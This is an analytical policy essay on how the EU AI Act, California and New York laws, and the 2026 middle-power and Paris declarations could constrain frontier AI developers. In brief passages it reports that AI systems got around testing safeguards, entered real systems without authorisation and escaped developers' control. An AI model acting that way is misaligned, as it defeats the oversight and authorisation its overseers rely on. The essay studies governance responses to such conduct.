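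The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had much weaker enforcement. American manufacturers adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For more than a decade, members largely assessed themselves and hardly ever faced expulsion. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution no faster than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent, but their companion study found that it reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. One likely reason for the difference is that explosions are obvious, expensive and bad for the whole industry's reputation, while slightly higher emissions attract little attention.

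AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' incentives, since one developer's accident could bring regulation on all of them, and the pauses of 2026 followed highly visible incidents. But American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and no regulator can shut down a frontier developer that ignores a bad review the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

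If the federal government lost interest, the Accord's meetings and deadlines would probably lapse. Anthropic's agreement with METR could continue, because it depends on the company's consent. State attorneys general could still sue over false statements. ITPro reports that California has already sued OpenAI, citing about 80 incidents that the state says showed a loss of control. Foreign governments would have to rely on the evaluators' public reports and any conditions they could attach to sales in their own markets.

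## Market access: national and regional law, and coalitions without the great powers

A government can set conditions on what foreign companies sell in its territory without their home state's consent. *Market access* is permission to sell in a jurisdiction, and companies that would never admit foreign inspectors may follow foreign rules to keep it. The European Union relies on market access in its AI Act, which is an *extraterritorial rule*, meaning that it applies to firms outside the lawmaker's territory. A Californian developer that offers a model in Europe has much the same duties as a French one.

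### Comply, split the product or leave

A company facing a large market's rules can follow them everywhere, offer a separate product in that market, or leave it. Suppose a developer earns $8 billion a year in profit in the EU and $30 billion elsewhere. The table shows what each choice would cost the developer under three possible rules, in billions of dollars a year.

| EU rule | Comply everywhere | Comply only in the EU | Leave the EU | Cheapest choice |
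|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and reports | 1 | 1.5 | 8 | Comply everywhere |
| Three-month delay before release | 9.5 | 2 | 8 | Delay only in the EU |
| Limit on everything the company trains | 12 | Impossible | 8 | Leave |

Keeping two versions of a model costs more than testing one properly, so the company follows the testing rule worldwide. A delay costs a quarter of the year's profit wherever it applies, so the company confines it to Europe. The limit on training would let rivals overtake the company in every market, so it would rather lose the European one. Judging by this example, whose figures are invented, a market can spread cheap rules abroad much more easily than expensive ones.

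Developers have often chosen the middle option. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but to the EU only in July. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached most of the EU nearly three months after the United States, and Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months late. From September 2024, Meta's licence for some of its Llama models excluded people and companies based in the EU. The companies that gave reasons mostly blamed privacy or competition law, but they could respond to a safety law the same way.

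### When one market's rules spread

The *Brussels effect* is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the worldwide spread of European rules through companies' own choices. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she gives five conditions for it.

| Bradford's condition | How well frontier AI meets it |
|---|---|
| A large market | Well: the EU has about 450 million people and 18 per cent of world output |
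| The capacity to regulate | Partly: the EU has strong legal powers but few specialists |
| Strict rules | Partly: the rules are stricter than American federal law, but political support for them has weakened |
| A target that can't move away | Well for sales, since European users stay in Europe wherever a company trains its models |
| A product that is costly to split by region | It depends on the rule |

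Even the EU has limited capacity to enforce its AI rules. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, put the planned budget of the EU's AI Office at €46.5 million, compared with €116 million for the British safety institute. They expect regulators of frontier developers to struggle because the companies know more, pay better and can hire away the regulators' staff. Only a handful of jurisdictions, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can enforce their digital rules abroad.

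The last condition, that making a separate version for each market is impractical, is the hardest to meet. Apple gave the iPhone a USB-C socket worldwide in 2023, before an EU deadline, because making two kinds of phone would have been inconvenient. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can fairly easily switch it off for European users. Earlier work, such as deciding what to test for or protecting the model from theft, is harder to split by market. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung similarly argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a rule is more likely to spread if complying with it changes an early stage of development.

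This matters more for frontier AI than for phones. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, keeping it out of Europe does little to protect Europeans while people elsewhere can use it. A European safety rule protects Europeans from that kind of disaster only if the developer follows it everywhere.

### What the EU requires of frontier developers

Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, give customers who build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements unless their models pose systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold for such risk, or of learning that it will.

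The developer of a systemic-risk model must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks the tests reveal. The developer must report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to adopt a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and give the AI Office a report on each model. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and the first list of signatories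 included no Chinese developer. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

If the AI Office suspects a breach, it can go through several steps.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | It must state the legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself or appoint experts, with access that can include source code | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
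| Measures | Require compliance or safer design, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Orders to reduce risk need serious, substantiated concern from an evaluation |
| Fine | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent, and EU judges can cancel or change the fine |

An independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. The Commission therefore doesn't have to find every problem itself, although much of the evidence still comes from the company under suspicion.

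A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined at most $1.2 billion. In the earlier example, losing the European market would cost $8 billion a year, so the power to restrict a model is the greater threat. That threat is also harder to carry out, because European customers would lose the model too.

The biggest gap in the Act is at the start of a model's lifecycle. The Commission's guidelines start that lifecycle at the main training run, so the safety duties can apply well before release, but only to models intended for the European market. A developer that used its most capable model only for its own research might fall outside the Act, even if that model was the one most likely to escape the developer's control.

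### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission doesn't have to announce a request for information, so an investigation can go on for months before the public hears of it.

The European Commission's record under other digital laws suggests penalties will take time. It opened its first investigations under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and fined Apple and Meta 13 months later. Under the Digital Services Act, it took two years to fine X, Elon Musk's social network. If the Commission hasn't fined a frontier developer by the end of 2026, that will be weak evidence about how strict it intends to be.

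cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, who said in September that negotiating a global treaty would take years while companies carried on as before. He argued that the EU and the American government could hold developers responsible now by consistently enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He has a point about the treaty. The AI Act, which needs no further signatures, is the only law of its size that could make a foreign developer open a frontier model to a public evaluator.

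But the Commission also has to be willing to impose a penalty large enough to deter a developer. Its €500 million fine on Apple was less than 2 per cent of the roughly $39 billion the law allowed. A fine at the same proportion of the AI Act's maximum would cost the $40 billion developer about $18 million. A developer could regard that as a minor expense, unless it also expected the Commission to restrict the model.

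### American pressure

The US government has treated European digital rules as trade barriers. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. After the EU fined X in December, American officials named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including the AI developer Mistral. They also denied visas to former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four others.

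That November the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months. American pressure probably made the Commission more cautious, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards that firms needed were late. The proposal did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement against frontier developers, and the Commission kept fining American companies throughout 2025.

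Smaller economies are less able to resist American pressure. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. A 2023 law lets the EU answer economic coercion with its own restrictions on goods and services, but using it requires the support of a large majority of member states. A government whose carmakers depend on American buyers may not want to risk those sales over an AI model.

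The United States can also put pressure on the companies. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned more than a dozen technology firms that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign laws might break American law. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 suggests a more direct method. Read literally, its ban on foreign users would have covered evaluators sent by the AI Office, so Europe could still have banned the model but could not have examined it.

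### American states

The US federal government has no general safety law for frontier AI, but some states have started to write their own. This gives market-access rules an unusual advantage, because a developer would find it much harder to leave the California market than the European one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, a use the EU AI Act may not cover. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

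California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. The state can therefore punish a firm for ignoring the kind of voluntary promise described in the previous section. The firm can still change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state is enforcing honesty more than any particular level of safety. A $1 million fine is also small for a frontier developer.

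New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. An Illinois law of August 2025 instead bans the use of AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A rule on one use is easier to define than a rule on dangerous capabilities, but a company can comply by blocking that use only in Illinois.

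Congress could override these state laws, which is called *pre-emption*. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and the courts may not help him much, since in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

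State law can bind developers when the federal government is indifferent, and for a while even when it is hostile. But Congress could override state law if it were determined to. The worst outcome for foreign governments would be a federal law that overrode state laws without replacing them with anything comparable.

### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a statement by *middle powers*. These are states other than the United States and China that have enough wealth, market size or technology to affect AI rules when they act together. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), says that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation,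 and it makes three requests.

Companies should develop open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise. UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

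The official list has 22 names. Two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen's, for the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries.

| Group | Signatories at the launch |
|---|---|
| EU | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain, and the European Commission |
| Rest of Europe | Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Türkiye |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates |
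| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Americas | Canada |

Reports differ on how many countries signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 the next day, which may reflect a late signature or Finland's two names. Reports also disagree about France, but it is not on the official list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* described it as a non-signatory just after the launch. The statement stayed open to other leaders, so the launch list may not be final. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that India, Japan, South Korea and Britain also did not join.

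The signatories called for mandatory testing, but none undertook to pass a law requiring it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding, sets no capability thresholds and creates no agency. The text also doesn't ask anyone to slow down. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says that his country wants to benefit from AI and that the risks cross borders. That is a sensible reason to cooperate, but it doesn't establish any consequence for a developer that ignores the call.

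### The Paris follow-up

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The meeting produced a longer text that cites the September call and includes some companies. The full version is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée's page calls the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

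The declaration is more specific than the September call. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about. They also promise to build ways of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use", the stage that the AI Act covers least well. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. But developers need support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no level of risk at which anyone has to stop.

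It also commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities". A government could use that sentence to hold a company to national rules, but each country would remain free to have weak ones.

Sources disagree on which governments signed the Paris Call. Government.nl lists nine: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan lists the same six as signatories and the other three only as participants. The Dutch page may have merged the two lists, or the three may have signed later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. The United States and China did not sign either, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent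 took part.

The EU was not officially represented, according to Al Bayan, which is odd because it has the strongest law on the subject. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French communiqué. It reports that Britain intends to put AI high on the agenda of its 2027 G20 presidency, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries may supervise models differently. Taking the subject to the G20 would bring in the United States and China, but both would have to accept the wording.

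### What the coalition could withhold

| Resource | What the September signatories have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | About 15 per cent of world output, or 25 per cent if the whole EU follows the Commission | The United States and China, with more than 40 per cent between them |
| Chip supply | Dutch lithography machines and the German mirrors inside them | Taiwan's factories, South Korean memory and Japanese equipment |
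| Data centres | Part of the tenth of AI computing that is outside the United States and China | The other nine-tenths, and freedom from American rules on the chips they do have |
| Researchers | Part of the 30 per cent of leading researchers who work outside the two countries | The 42 per cent in the United States and 28 per cent in China |
| Developers | Smaller firms such as Canada's Cohere and Germany's Black Forest Labs | The leading developers |

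The output figures are rough totals from International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025. The researcher figures come from the think tank MacroPolo's study of papers at a leading 2022 conference, so they are somewhat old.

The coalition's main asset is its customers. If the whole EU joined, the group would be about as large a market as the United States, and few companies could afford to lose access to it. But the EU already has its own law, and the 12 signatories outside it contribute only about 7 per cent of world output. Norway and Iceland usually adopt EU market rules anyway. The non-EU signatories may matter mainly because they make it harder for a developer to treat Europe as a single awkward region.

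The chip suppliers would give the coalition a far stronger threat, but only the Dutch government controls one of the main chokepoints, and it would face American retaliation if it used that control against American firms. Data centres in the Gulf or Norway provide some influence over the companies that use them, but a developer could move its next training run elsewhere, leaving the host with an expensive facility and less influence over that developer.

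### The case that they can act alone

Hacker and colleagues argue that the rest of the world has more power than it seems to, because it can regulate *deployers*, the businesses that adapt a model to a particular use. A hospital software company, for example, can't escape its national regulator by moving to California. There are many such companies, and those that follow the rules have a reason to report competitors that don't. They also want safer models from developers, so that they don't carry all the liability. To influence developers, Hacker and colleagues recommend shaping technical standards, since each national standards body usually has one vote and the EU treats compliance with its recognised standards as evidence of compliance with the law.

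In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls on every country to license AI development, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. These measures would need no treaty, since each country would act within its own territory.

Governments have already changed a developer's conduct this way. In January 2026 people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and regulators in Europe, Britain and California opened investigations. Within about two weeks X stopped all users worldwide from having Grok edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but it blocked some related requests only where they were illegal. The harm was obvious, though,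 and fixing it cost the company very little.

The threat of a ban is more believable if customers have an alternative. Suppose the model sold by the developer in the earlier example is worth $17 billion a year more to European users than they pay for it. Banning it would cost them $17 billion and the developer $8 billion, so the developer might expect the EU to give in first. If a rival that followed the rules offered users $14 billion more in value than they paid, the ban would cost them only $3 billion. The Tribune's argument that competition between Washington and Beijing for foreign markets gives other countries leverage depends on such a rival being available. The rival would also have to be safe, because a government would gain nothing by replacing an American model with a less safe Chinese one.

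AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models of their own. It argues that they otherwise have to choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind. Having their own models would make it easier for them to exclude foreign ones, but developing them would take years and probably require American chips. It would also add another competitor to the race that the September signatories want to control, and give the participating countries a reason to regulate their own developer leniently.

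### The case that they can only persuade

The main objection is that market access rules apply to sales, while much of the danger arises before a model is sold. No European ban would stop an American company from training a model in Texas and using it for its own research. Leicht's claim that agreements without the United States would be a farce is fair for training and internal use, and it is consistent with how a company would respond to the training limit in the first table.

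Middle powers also have to expect retaliation. Aguirre's institute notes that Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The defeat of the shipping charge in 2025 shows how well American threats can work on such a group. They worked because each government feared a specific penalty and stood to gain only a small share of the benefit.

Still, the two cases apply to different promises. Middle powers can probably make developers test models, report incidents and admit evaluators, because these duties cost less than access to the market is worth and companies tend to follow one practice everywhere. They can also punish a company that lies about meeting these duties. On training limits or unreleased models, they can offer arguments, evidence and technical standards, and hope that American voters and state legislators adopt them.

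| Mechanism | Who detects a breach | Who punishes | What punishing costs | If the United States is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, its scientific panel, business customers, and developers' own reports | The Commission | European users may lose a model, and exporters may face tariffs | The law stands, but evidence and political will could suffer |
| Californian and New York laws | Developers' reports and whistleblowers | State attorneys general | Mostly legal costs | Congress could override them |
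| September call and Paris declaration | Nobody yet, though national institutes could help | Each government, under its own laws | Lost access and American retaliation | The texts stand, but few members would confront Washington alone |

The coalition might improve its chances by agreeing in advance on when its members would suspend a particular model together. A joint suspension after a serious AI incident could work like the grounding of the 737 MAX. Washington would find it harder to single out one country if 20 acted on the same day. But the members would first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and the September text leaves the thresholds to an institution that doesn't yet exist.
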